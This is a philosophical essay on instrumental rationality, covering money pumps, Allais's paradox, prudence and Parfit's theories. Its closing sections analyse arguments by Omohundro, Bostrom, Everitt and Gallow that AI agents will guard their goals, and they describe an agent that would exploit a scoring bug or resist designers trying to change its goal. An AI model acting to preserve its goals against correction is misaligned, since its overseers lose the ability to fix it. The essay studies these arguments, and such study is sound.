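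A money-pump argument can also be made without money. *Rational choice* proposes that your choices are rational if they never allow you to reach, through a series of decisions, an outcome you would not have chosen directly from everything the series could lead to. This standard does limit choices over ends, but only weakly. It does not depend on what the outcomes are, so the poisoner can meet it as easily as the physician.

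These arguments show that cyclic preferences can be bad for the professor by her own standards. But a professor who never meets such a dean may lose nothing. If her preferences are still irrational, it must be because they conflict with one another, and such a dean would merely exploit the conflict. The money pump therefore seems better as an illustration of incoherence than as a proof that incoherence is always a failure to take the means to one's ends.

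### Hard comparisons and risky choices

Gustafsson thinks that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory. Completeness is one of the hardest to defend. A donor might be unable to say whether it is better to teach two people to read or to help two others live to sixty. She need not find these equally good. If she did, adding a few free books to the reading lessons should make her prefer the lessons, but she may still be unable to say which option is better.

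Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this, since rationality may govern the judgements people make without requiring them to make any particular judgement. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. We can then represent her preferences with several utility functions instead of one. Isaac Levi proposed that she may choose any option that is best according to at least one of them.

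A dean could still take advantage of her. She might swap lessons with books for the help to reach sixty, then swap that help for lessons without books, and so lose the books for nothing. But she doesn't prefer what she gets in either swap to what she gives up, so her preferences don't lead her into a loss as the professor's do. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she has already given up.

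Independence conflicts with a common attitude to risk. Maurice Allais, a French economist, presented the problem in 1953. In this version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **Lottery 2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **Lottery 3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **Lottery 4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

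Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, they imply:

Lottery 2 over lottery 1: 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500)

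Lottery 3 over lottery 4: 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400)

Buchak responded in 2013 with a theory that allows people to differ in how much weight they give to risk, as well as in what they want and believe. She values a gamble with chance p of the better of two outcomes by taking the utility of the worse outcome and adding r(p) times the difference in utility. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 units is worth 25 rather than 50. A gentler curve than p² can produce the preferences Allais described. If Buchak is right, people can differ in more ways than von Neumann and Morgenstern thought and still be consistent.

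Broome suggested keeping the independence axiom and changing the description of the outcomes. Getting nothing may be worse if you turned down a guaranteed $2,400, because you would regret it. If we count getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without it as different outcomes, the preferences no longer violate the axiom. Such a redescription is natural in the case of regret, but Broome saw that Humeans who rely on redescriptions face a problem.

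### Maurice's holidays

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguished extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both think that no single preference can be irrational, but only moderate Humeans think that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Most instrumentalists would like to be moderate so that they can criticise the professor's cycle without criticising any of her ends, but Broome argued that they cannot be.

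His example is a traveller called Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks that staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle, like the professor's.

Maurice can answer that staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down mountaineering, so staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. From best to worst, he ranks his four outcomes as staying at home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. This ranking contains no cycle.

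The trouble is that anyone can do the same with any cycle. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in more than one comparison. If we always include in an option what the person turned down to get it, no option appears in more than one of her actual choices, and no pattern of choices can break the rule. Broome's argument then runs as follows:

1. If people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity does not rule out any pattern of preferences among options they could actually choose between.
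2. To prevent this, we must limit the distinctions. We could say that outcomes differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people draw any distinctions they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a way that makes a preference rational.
3. On either proposal, some preferences are irrational because of what they are preferences for.
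4. A Humean cannot accept that. She must therefore become extreme or stop being a Humean.

Dreier replied in 1996 that Maurice's own concerns can set the limit. We can ask whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. He could never face this choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would mean turning it down, but he can still have a view about it. If he cares about not being a coward, his preferences make sense. If he failed to notice the cycle, or noticed it but did not care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, he is irrational by his own standards. Dreier's reply works only if preferences are judgements, since nobody can be disposed to make a choice that could never arise.

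*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong result for some travellers. Suppose a woman prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails the test, which was designed for him, because she has no special feelings about turning down the mountains. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but she would then have to consider many impossible choices.

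The article defends moderate Humeans in another way. Decision theorists assume that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about, so their theory has no bearing on whether the description is legitimate. On this view, Broome has found a gap that a separate theory of how people represent their choices should fill.

This seems a good defence, as long as there are facts about what people care about besides the pattern of their choices. If it does not matter to the professor whether she has turned down contract B, she cannot escape criticism by saying that contract A becomes a different contract once she has. We might find out whether it matters to her by looking for the simplest account of her attitudes that fits everything else she says and does. The Humean has to accept that choices alone never prove anyone inconsistent, and that people who really care about absurd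 distinctions can have almost any pattern of preferences. But these conclusions are less strange than Hume's claim, if she already accepts it, that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason.

### Sen's rational fools

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists were often not neutral about ends. He quoted the Victorian economist F. Y. Edgeworth, who took it as the first principle of economics that every agent is "actuated only by self interest". Sen thought that people also act from commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. You act from sympathy if you help a torture victim partly because hearing about the torture upsets you. You act from commitment if the torture does not make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains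 that, for Sen, a person's own welfare may be just one of several considerations that shape her choice.

An economist can reply that utilities represent whatever people prefer, so a committed person maximises her utility like anybody else. In *Rational fools*, Sen called this approach "definitional egoism". This description of commitment is consistent with the axioms. But if every consistent person counts as maximising her own utility, maximising it is no evidence that she is selfish or that she is better off with what she chooses.

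In 1993 Sen went further and argued that choices cannot be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. Suppose a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when she offers you the big apple and the small one, you politely take the small one. Somebody who knew only what you took would see a cycle, but would see nothing wrong after learning that you wanted to enjoy your fruit without being greedy. Unlike two statements, which can contradict each other on their own, two choices conflict only in light of what you were trying to do.

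Sen took this as a reason for a broader theory. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, he thinks of rationality as reasoned scrutiny, which can include consistency and maximisation if they are suitably defined. For Sen, this scrutiny extends to people's aims as well as their choices. Instrumentalists can accept his argument about the fruit without agreeing that rationality extends to scrutinising aims. We have to know that the poisoner wants the man dead to see that he has picked the right drug, but we don't have to think he has any reason to want it.

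## Whether concern for one's future is rationally required

The axioms that allow the poisoner to want his patient dead also allow people to neglect themselves. Suppose Tom is at a party, deciding whether to have four more drinks. They would give him 10 units of pleasure tonight, and he knows that the hangover would cost him 30 tomorrow. If *w* is the weight he now gives to tomorrow, the drinks are worth this much to him:

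10 − 30*w*

For someone who cared equally about both days, *w* would be 1 and the drinks would be worth −20, so they would go home. Tom doesn't care about tomorrow at all, so for him *w* is 0 and the drinks are worth 10. He would keep drinking as long as he gave tomorrow less than a third of the weight he gives tonight.

Tom, like the gambler who bets his savings for the thrill, has no false beliefs and has consistent preferences. If the drinks wouldn't spoil anything else he wants, and he gets to the bar before it closes, an instrumentalist has to say he has reasoned well. Hume would have agreed, since he thought it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's lesser good to one's greater good, even knowingly.

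People are prudent because they care about their future, and the means-end requirement doesn't supply that concern. This is easy to overlook because most people do want tomorrow to go well, so they usually look after themselves when they take the means to their ends.

### Why prudence does not come free

Korsgaard argued in *The Myth of Egoism* that instrumentalists are not entitled to what she calls the egoistic principle, on which people should maximise the satisfaction of their own desires. Many economists and philosophers accept this principle while also holding that practical reason is only about means. But the principle requires everyone to pursue a particular end, the greatest total satisfaction, and to prefer it to anything else they want when the two conflict.

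Defenders say the total is not an extra end, because it consists of as many as possible of the ends a person already has. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that since each person's happiness is a good, the sum of everyone's happiness is a good too. Producing the largest sum may require sacrificing your happiness, and you can reasonably ask why you should agree to that. Similarly, satisfying as many as possible of the desires Tom will ever have may require frustrating the one he cares about tonight.

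An egoist might answer that Tom does not really want the drinks. But an addict who wants heroin knows what it is and wants it anyway. Korsgaard objects, as she did in the case of Howard and the needles, that identifying someone's "real" desires introduces a standard for ends.

Korsgaard also doubts that egoists can explain what they want people to maximise. She retells a story that John Rawls used in his classes, in which the devil offers a man leaving for war a choice. Either his family will thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are thriving. He will forget having chosen. If he should maximise his *feeling* of satisfaction, he should choose misery for his family, which is mad if he loves them. If he should instead maximise the actual fulfilment of his desires, egoists have to say how much each desire counts. They could weigh each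 desire by how good a reason it gives him, but then egoism would only tell him to do what he has most reason to do. So they must weigh desires by their strength. Korsgaard concludes that egoism depends on a particular theory of what is good for people, and that the means-end requirement does not support this theory.

This argument is convincing against instrumentalists who assume that prudence is part of their theory. It is less convincing against those who say only that Tom should do what he now most wants, all things considered, because they don't need a total for his whole life. But they must give up the claim that rationality requires him to be prudent. Korsgaard herself suggests a weaker requirement, that people pursuing one project should consider its effects on their others. Tom can easily meet this requirement if he has no projects that extend beyond tonight.

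### Nagel on timeless reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that people like Tom misunderstand their reasons. If I will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, I have a reason to start learning it now, even if I feel no desire to. Nagel thought that reasons are timeless in this sense, so that if there will be a reason for something, there is already a reason to promote it. Applied to Tom, his argument is roughly this:

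1. Tomorrow Tom will judge that he has a reason to be rid of his headache, and this judgement will be able to move him.
2. He thinks of himself as someone who lasts through time, and of tonight as one time among others that are equally real.
3. So he should be able to make the same judgement tonight, from a standpoint that favours no particular time, and it should be able to move him now.
4. If it can't, he is treating his future self as unreal.

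Nagel made a parallel argument about other people. He held that someone who sees no reason to relieve a stranger's pain is thinking as if no one else were real.

The third step is doubtful. Tom can believe that tomorrow will come, that the headache will be his, and that it will hurt as much as one tonight would. He can even agree that he will then have a reason to get rid of it. An instrumentalist will say that Tom doesn't care yet. Tom need not doubt that he will exist in the morning, just as someone indifferent to strangers need not doubt that they exist. Nagel's argument works only if fully accepting that a pain is real includes seeing a reason to prevent it, which instrumentalists deny. Nagel later accepted that some reasons are reasons only for a particular person, as Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

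### The self-interest theory and the present-aim theory

Parfit asked whether someone could accept that reasons differ between people but deny that they differ between times. The self-interest theory takes this position. It holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) observed that moralists call this view egoism when they attack it, while Hume's followers call it prudence.

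Its rival is the present-aim theory, on which what it is rational to do now depends on one's aims now. Parfit distinguished three versions:

- **Instrumental:** You have most reason to do what would best fulfil your present desires.
- **Deliberative:** You have most reason to do what would best achieve what you would want now if you knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences.
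- **Critical:** Some desires are irrational in themselves, and others may be rationally required. If your desires are not irrational, you have most reason to do what would best fulfil them.

Tom is irrational according to the self-interest theory, but not according to the instrumental version of the present-aim theory. On the deliberative version, whether he is irrational depends on whether he would still ignore tomorrow after vividly imagining the hangover. Plato thought that people neglect the future because they see it less clearly, but Parfit doubted that this is always the reason. He imagined a volunteer who pictures a pain and a pleasure in detail before learning when each will happen. She might refuse the pair if told that the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year, but accept it if told the reverse, although she had imagined them equally vividly.

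None of these versions requires people to care only about the present. Suppose you are in agony that will end for good in a minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once, but the agony would return a few minutes later and last fifty years. If rationality required you to improve your present state of mind whatever the consequences, you should press the button. On the present-aim theory, you should not press it if you now want to avoid fifty years of agony.

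### Attacked from two sides

Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is unstable because it treats people and times differently.

| | Between people | Between times |
|---|---|---|
| **Impartial morality** | Neutral | Neutral |
| **Self-interest theory** | Partial | Neutral |
| **Present-aim theory** | Partial | Partial |

A self-interest theorist might criticise Proximus, Parfit's imaginary man who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. Proximus often postpones a pain, knowing that this will make it worse.

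1. The theorist says that a pain is no less painful for being further away in time.
2. Proximus agrees, but points out that a pain is no less painful for being someone else's. If that is a good argument against ignoring later pains, it is also a good argument against ignoring other people's, and impartial morality wins.
3. The theorist replies that he may give special weight to his own pain because he is asking what *he* has reason to do.
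4. Proximus answers that he is asking what he has reason to do *now*. If reasons can be relative to a person, they can be relative to a person at a time, and the present-aim theory wins.

The theorist can correctly add that Proximus's later pain will still be his own, but this only restates the difference between people and times. The theorist has to show that this difference matters.

Changes in desire make the theorist's position harder to defend. From the age of seven until he was 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his staying interested. He did lose interest, though he never came to think less of poetry. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, he still had a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe. But if he could ignore that desire because it was past, it is unclear why he had to give a future desire as much weight as a present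 one.

Changes in values are a still harder problem for the self-interest theory. Nagel described a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Even if he thinks these future values are worthless, the theory requires him to give them the same weight as his present ones, discounting only for doubt about whether he will come to hold them. Parfit thought this was clearly irrational, because people have to act on the values they now believe to be justified.

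Most of us would rather learn that we suffered for several hours yesterday than that we will suffer for one hour later today. A self-interest theorist who thinks timing can never matter, even for pain, has to call this preference irrational. He might say that evolution explains it, but few people would accept that it is a mistake to be relieved when a painful operation is over.

The weak point of Parfit's argument is its comparison between "I" and "now". The two words might work alike even if the differences they mark are not equally important. Every later time in Tom's life will be "now" for him, but nobody else will ever be "I" for him. Parfit granted that this objection has some force, but he had another argument that does not depend on the comparison. He imagined choosing a painful death to save several other people, when he could have let them die and lived a good life without remorse.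 The self-interest theory implies that this choice is irrational. Parfit thought it could not be, because a desire to save others is at least as rational as a desire that one's own life go well.

This seems right, but it doesn't help Tom, who isn't sacrificing tomorrow's well-being for anyone else. Parfit preferred the critical version of the present-aim theory, which can require people to care equally about every part of their own future without requiring them to care about it more than anything else. On that view, Tom could be irrational even though the self-interest theory is false.

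### Compensation

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) gives a reason to treat people and times differently. Rawls and Robert Nozick objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, since it requires some people to bear losses so that others can gain more, and those who bear the losses get nothing back. If Tom goes home early, however, he loses 10 tonight and avoids losing 30 tomorrow, so he makes the sacrifice and also receives the benefit. If he gave up his evening to spare a stranger a headache, nobody would compensate him.

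On Brink's account, prudence allows a person to treat periods of life differently. Tom may give less weight to a distant year because he is less likely to be alive then, or save more money for a period when he will be able to enjoy it more. If a life that improves is better than one that declines, he may prefer to have good things later. The timing of a benefit matters only insofar as it affects how good his life is as a whole.

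The appeal to compensation makes the self-interest theory look much less arbitrary. Proximus might object that the benefit goes to Tom tomorrow and not to Tom tonight. A defender can reply that Tom tonight is not a separate person who could have a complaint. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* offers some support for this reply. She argues that even if no deep fact makes me the same person as whoever has my body later, I have practical reasons to regard us as the same agent. Even at one moment, I may have conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so I have to act as one agent. Since careers and friendships take years, choosing one means thinking of the person who will continue it as myself.

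Neither argument gives Tom much reason to stop drinking. Korsgaard's argument works best for people with long-term projects, and Tom has none. He can also agree with Brink that he would be compensated, and reply that the compensation is something he doesn't want. Compensation explains why asking him to make the sacrifice would not be unfair, but it shows that refusing is irrational only if we already assume that he must care about his life as a whole.

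### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit thought some attitudes to the future are irrational whatever a person wants. He imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will be worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

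The man who prefers agony on a Tuesday makes no mistake about the facts, so Hume's followers have to say that his preference is beyond criticism. Parfit replied that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". The fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit made the same criticism of a man who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after them. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Tom is similar, since he cares fully about what happens before he goes to bed and not at all about the morning.

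Street answered that once we describe such a man in detail, he is not clearly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her paper as considering two versions of the case. In the first, the man starts to care about his pain when Tuesday arrives, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a new agent took over his body each week. In the second, he stays indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that he feels his pain on Tuesdays with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals. He does not suffer from it as he would on other days, so it makes sense for him to schedule operations for Tuesdays.

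The post objects that Indy is only avoiding suffering, and tests this by giving him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment never starts. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

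This is a good objection, and there is a simpler one. Parfit stipulated that on Tuesdays his man cares in the normal way about what happens to him, so he is the man at war with himself, not Indy. Street's description of that war doesn't make his choice on Monday look more sensible. She can still say that his reasons depend on what he values, however strange that is, and that our intuitions about such an alien mind are poor evidence. Instrumentalists can say the same, but they have to set aside a very strong impression that he is irrational. The example is especially awkward for them because it involves no moral claim, so they can't reply, as Foot did in 1972, that the man is wicked without being irrational. They might explain his mistake through his later desire to be free of the pain, as Sobel does in answering Parfit's argument about agony, but then they are no longer counting only present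 desires.

### Rationality at a time, and selves with different values

Nagel also objected that if reasons were based on present desires, I might have reason to "lay traps and insurmountable obstacles in the way of my future self". Even without traps, someone who always follows her present aims can achieve each of them less well than if she had not. Suppose Sara has £100 to give away each day. On Monday she cares only about saving a wood, and on Tuesday only about saving a library. A sponsor doubles gifts to the library on Monday and gifts to the wood on Tuesday. If she follows her present aims, the wood and the library get £100 each. If she gave to the library on Monday and the wood on Tuesday, they would get £200 each.

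Parfit replied that the self-interest theory has the same problem between people. Anna and Ben, the traders who leave each other empty parcels, would both do better if neither followed it. If this doesn't refute a theory about what is rational for one person, Sara's case doesn't refute a theory about what is rational at one time.

Brian Hedden developed this idea in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He argues that all requirements of rationality concern a person's attitudes at a single time, and that your beliefs about what you want at other times should affect what is rational for you only in the way your beliefs about what other people want do. On this view Sara is not irrational, any more than Anna and Ben are. Tom's knowledge that he will want to be rid of a headache tomorrow has no more bearing on what is rational for him tonight than his knowledge that the barman will want to be rid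 of one. This is hard to accept, but it follows naturally if only present aims count.

Richard Pettigrew takes a different approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like a group that has to make a joint decision. In one of his examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values independence over conformity, but she knows that police work would probably reverse this. Suppose she now rates life in the police at 3 and life in conservation at 7. If she joined the police she would come to rate her life at 9, and if she went into conservation she would rate it at 6. The results depend on how much weight she gives to her later self:

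| Weight on later self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 7 |
| **Half** | 6 | 6.5 |
| **Three quarters** | 7.5 | 6.25 |

The calculation assumes that we can measure both selves' utilities on one scale, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not allow. Pettigrew accepts that his method needs such comparisons and tries to explain how they are possible. He also thinks that past selves can deserve some weight because of the sacrifices they made, so he might advise Parfit to write poetry occasionally.

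His method is more appealing than ignoring Aneri's future values or treating them as if she already held them. But she still has to choose the weights, and consistency alone does not determine what they should be. Tom could use the same method and still order another drink if he gave tomorrow's self no weight.

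## Whether means-end rationality requires keeping one's ends

Aneri knows that joining the police would change what she values. If she cares about her independence now, that seems a reason for her to stay out, because once she has come to prefer conformity, she will do little to protect her independence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that rational agents in general, including future AI systems that could alter their own goals, will usually protect their final goals from change, whatever those goals are, because an agent is less likely to achieve a goal it has stopped pursuing.

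Omohundro called this tendency a "drive" in 2008. *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant only a disposition, though some critics thought he was attributing human desires to machines. Bostrom later listed goal preservation among the things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, along with survival, better thinking, technology and resources. The agent need not value its goal system for its own sake. A machine that makes paperclips would keep its goal, as it would keep its wire, because losing either would mean fewer paperclips.

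Keeping a goal does not always help an agent achieve it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button gives it the goal of pressing the other one instead. It can keep its present goal only by never pressing the left button, and then it would never do what it wants.

### The timing problem

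Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that means-end rationality requires agents to keep their goals at all. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. The argument that she has made no mistake about means runs as follows:

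1. Means-end rationality faults an agent only for failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time.
2. On the first day Marian has the goal, and she paints.
3. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time is she irrational about means.

Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is often rational. They claim only that deliberately dropping a goal is not in itself a failure to take a means that rationality requires. They do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

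The argument depends on separating rationality about means from rationality about ends. If Marian had promised her neighbour a blue wall, we could say she had good reason to keep her end. If painting was the only thing that cheered her up, we could call her imprudent. But Omohundro and Bostrom can't rely on criticisms like these, because they want their claim to cover agents with almost any final goal, including agents that have no moral beliefs and no well-being to lose.

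Under both the wide-scope and narrow-scope readings, the means-end requirement allows people to give up their ends, so the swimmer who hasn't registered may give up the race. If he does, he has changed his mind, which Marian has not yet done when she walks past the button.

### Marian at the button

Critics have replied that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she intends to paint the wall, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to press the button, and does not intend to press it. The means-end requirement forbids this combination. She can't put the decision off, just as the swimmer couldn't once registration was about to close. She fails to finish the wall only on the second day, but the requirement is about taking the means, not about succeeding.

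Southan, Ward and Semler call this the "delay objection". They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure today that she will lack something she needs tomorrow. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because she would then fail to achieve the goal only after she had stopped caring about the wall.

Such an exception seems hard to justify. Suppose the button instead stops a lorry from taking away the only blue paint overnight. If Marian intends to finish the wall and doesn't press the button, she is plainly incoherent on the first day. In both cases she passes up something she believes she needs for an end she still has. The only difference is that in the original case she won't mind tomorrow, and the requirement doesn't depend on that.

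The critics' reply also has limits. Marian needs to keep her goal only if nobody else will finish the wall. And if she stops at the button, reconsiders and decides she doesn't care what colour the wall is, she has already given up the end when she passes up the means. So Southan, Ward and Semler seem right about an agent that gives up its goal outright, but wrong about one that still has the goal and knowingly lets it lapse.

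Bostrom's claim is still fairly plausible, because it is about what agents are likely to do. An agent that reasons only about means and wants only paperclips has no basis for deciding to stop wanting them. It might stop for no reason, and the means-end requirement wouldn't forbid that, but we would have no particular grounds for expecting it.

### Two ways of scoring the future

Many people who write about AI treat a goal as decision theorists do, as a way of scoring possible futures rather than as an intention. On this view, we have to ask which goal an agent uses to score a future in which its goal has changed.

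Suppose a machine will make ten paperclips today whatever it decides. Tonight it can keep its goal of making paperclips or replace it with the goal of making cakes. Under the paperclip goal, each paperclip is worth one point and each cake is worth nothing, and under the cake goal these values are reversed.

| | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output today** | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips |
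| **Output tomorrow** | 10 paperclips | 30 cakes |
| **Score by today's goal** | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| **Score by each day's own goal** | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

The machine will keep its present goal if it scores both days by that goal, but it will switch if it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day. If switching would yield only five cakes, the second method would give 15 for switching and 20 for staying, so the machine would stay. This method requires a common scale for paperclips and cakes, which is the difficulty Pettigrew faced in comparing Aneri's present and future selves. A machine that counted only today's output would score 10 either way and have no preference.

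Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved general results about such agents. In their model an agent can choose a new goal at every step, along with its next action. A goal gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the goal it will have then. It does best by adopting a goal that gives every possible outcome a score of 1.
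- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present goal, but overlooks the fact that changing its goal would change what it does later. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present goal, but foresees how a change would affect its later choices. It makes only changes that leave it choosing equally well by its original goal, such as rewriting itself to compute faster.

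In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program and gets points for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that permanently sets its score to 1. The hedonistic agent would use the bug and then only have to make sure nobody restored the old goal. The realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because using it would give its later self no reason to play well. It would also resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and tried to change that goal.

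*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result about agents that judge changes by their present goals, but it assumed that they change themselves only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues did not make this assumption, and concluded that Omohundro's argument works only for agents that can foresee the effects of changing themselves and that judge those effects by their present goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the argument under much the same conditions, for an agent intelligent enough to predict such effects and concerned only with maximising its present utility function.

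We might expect any very capable agent to have foresight, but we can't infer from its skill alone whether it will judge the future by its present goal.

### What the goal is about

We can describe the hedonistic agent as keeping one goal throughout, which is to score highly on whatever it is aiming at. Switching to cakes is an excellent means to that goal, so the agent isn't bad at taking means.

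People's ends differ in the same way. A father who wants his children to thrive would refuse a drug that made him cheerfully indifferent to them. But a woman who plays tennis only because she wants a hobby can take up chess when her knees fail and lose nothing she wanted. Marian could be like either of them. She needs to press the button if her end is that the wall should be blue, but not if her end is to paint for as long as she feels like it, because then pressing the button is not a means to her end. The means-end requirement is the same in every case, but what it demands depends on the agent's end.

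In discussing the paper, Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect those same preferences. He said the paper's only target was the argument that derives goal preservation from means-end rationality alone. This is a large concession in practice, because an agent doesn't need a special desire to stay the same in order to protect its goal. A goal about the world, such as making paperclips, is enough if the agent uses it to judge the whole future.

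### Randomly chosen desires

How common would such goals be among agents we knew nothing about? Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents its desires by giving each way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy them. If intelligence makes no desire more likely than another, as Bostrom thinks, we can treat these numbers as chosen at random. Gallow takes this to involve three assumptions:

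- We expect Sia to value every outcome equally.
- Sia is as likely to value an outcome more than that by a given amount as to value it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia values one outcome tells us nothing about how much it values any other.

In a single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. The result is different when Sia can change its desires before choosing. Suppose it will choose between two prizes, A and B, if it keeps its desires, and will certainly choose A if it changes them. If it cares only about the prizes, it never has a reason to change its desires. Half the time it prefers A, which it would get either way, and half the time it prefers B, which it can get only by keeping its desires.

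Unlike the agents that Everitt and colleagues studied, Sia might also care whether its desires change. Three outcomes then matter: keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. Sia is as likely as not to prefer the first to the third, and it might like the second best of all, so Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If we also assume that the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is two thirds. If Sia had nine prizes to choose from after keeping its desires, the same reasoning would give nine tenths.

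The bias arises because keeping its desires lets Sia choose later by its present standards, while changing them settles the result in advance. Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is also more likely to choose options that lead to more choices later. This can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing opens up more choices. Assuming also that the values are normally distributed, Gallow found a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

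Critics complained that Gallow's models leave out actions, such as acquiring resources, that would put Sia in a better position later. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not about one model, and that the later results cover multi-stage decisions. The complaint somewhat weakens the negative findings, because we can learn little from single choices about preparing for later ones. It weakens the finding about desires less, since that finding comes from a two-stage decision.

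That finding depends on the decision Sia faces. Gallow thinks the same mechanism will operate in many other decisions but doesn't estimate how many, and the example of the agent with two buttons shows that it won't operate in every decision. The calculation also assumes that Sia judges the future by its present desires, so it doesn't apply to hedonistic agents. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. If training has this effect, the chance that an agent will protect its desires depends on which desires the training produces, and we can't learn that by choosing desires at random.

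## What skill at reaching goals shows about which goals are held

According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, if we know only that an AI system is extremely good at finding means, we know almost nothing about its final goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system might want only to count grains of sand, because it can search for the best plan for any goal.

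Bostrom deliberately wrote about intelligence rather than rationality, so he takes no side on whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. He only needs to claim that such a man could plan skilfully, which seems obvious. Opponents of instrumentalism can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. They think Villanelle ignores strong reasons to spare Eve, but they can agree that she is good at finding and killing people. The thesis doesn't support instrumentalism either, because a skilled agent with a monstrous goal may still have every reason to give it up.

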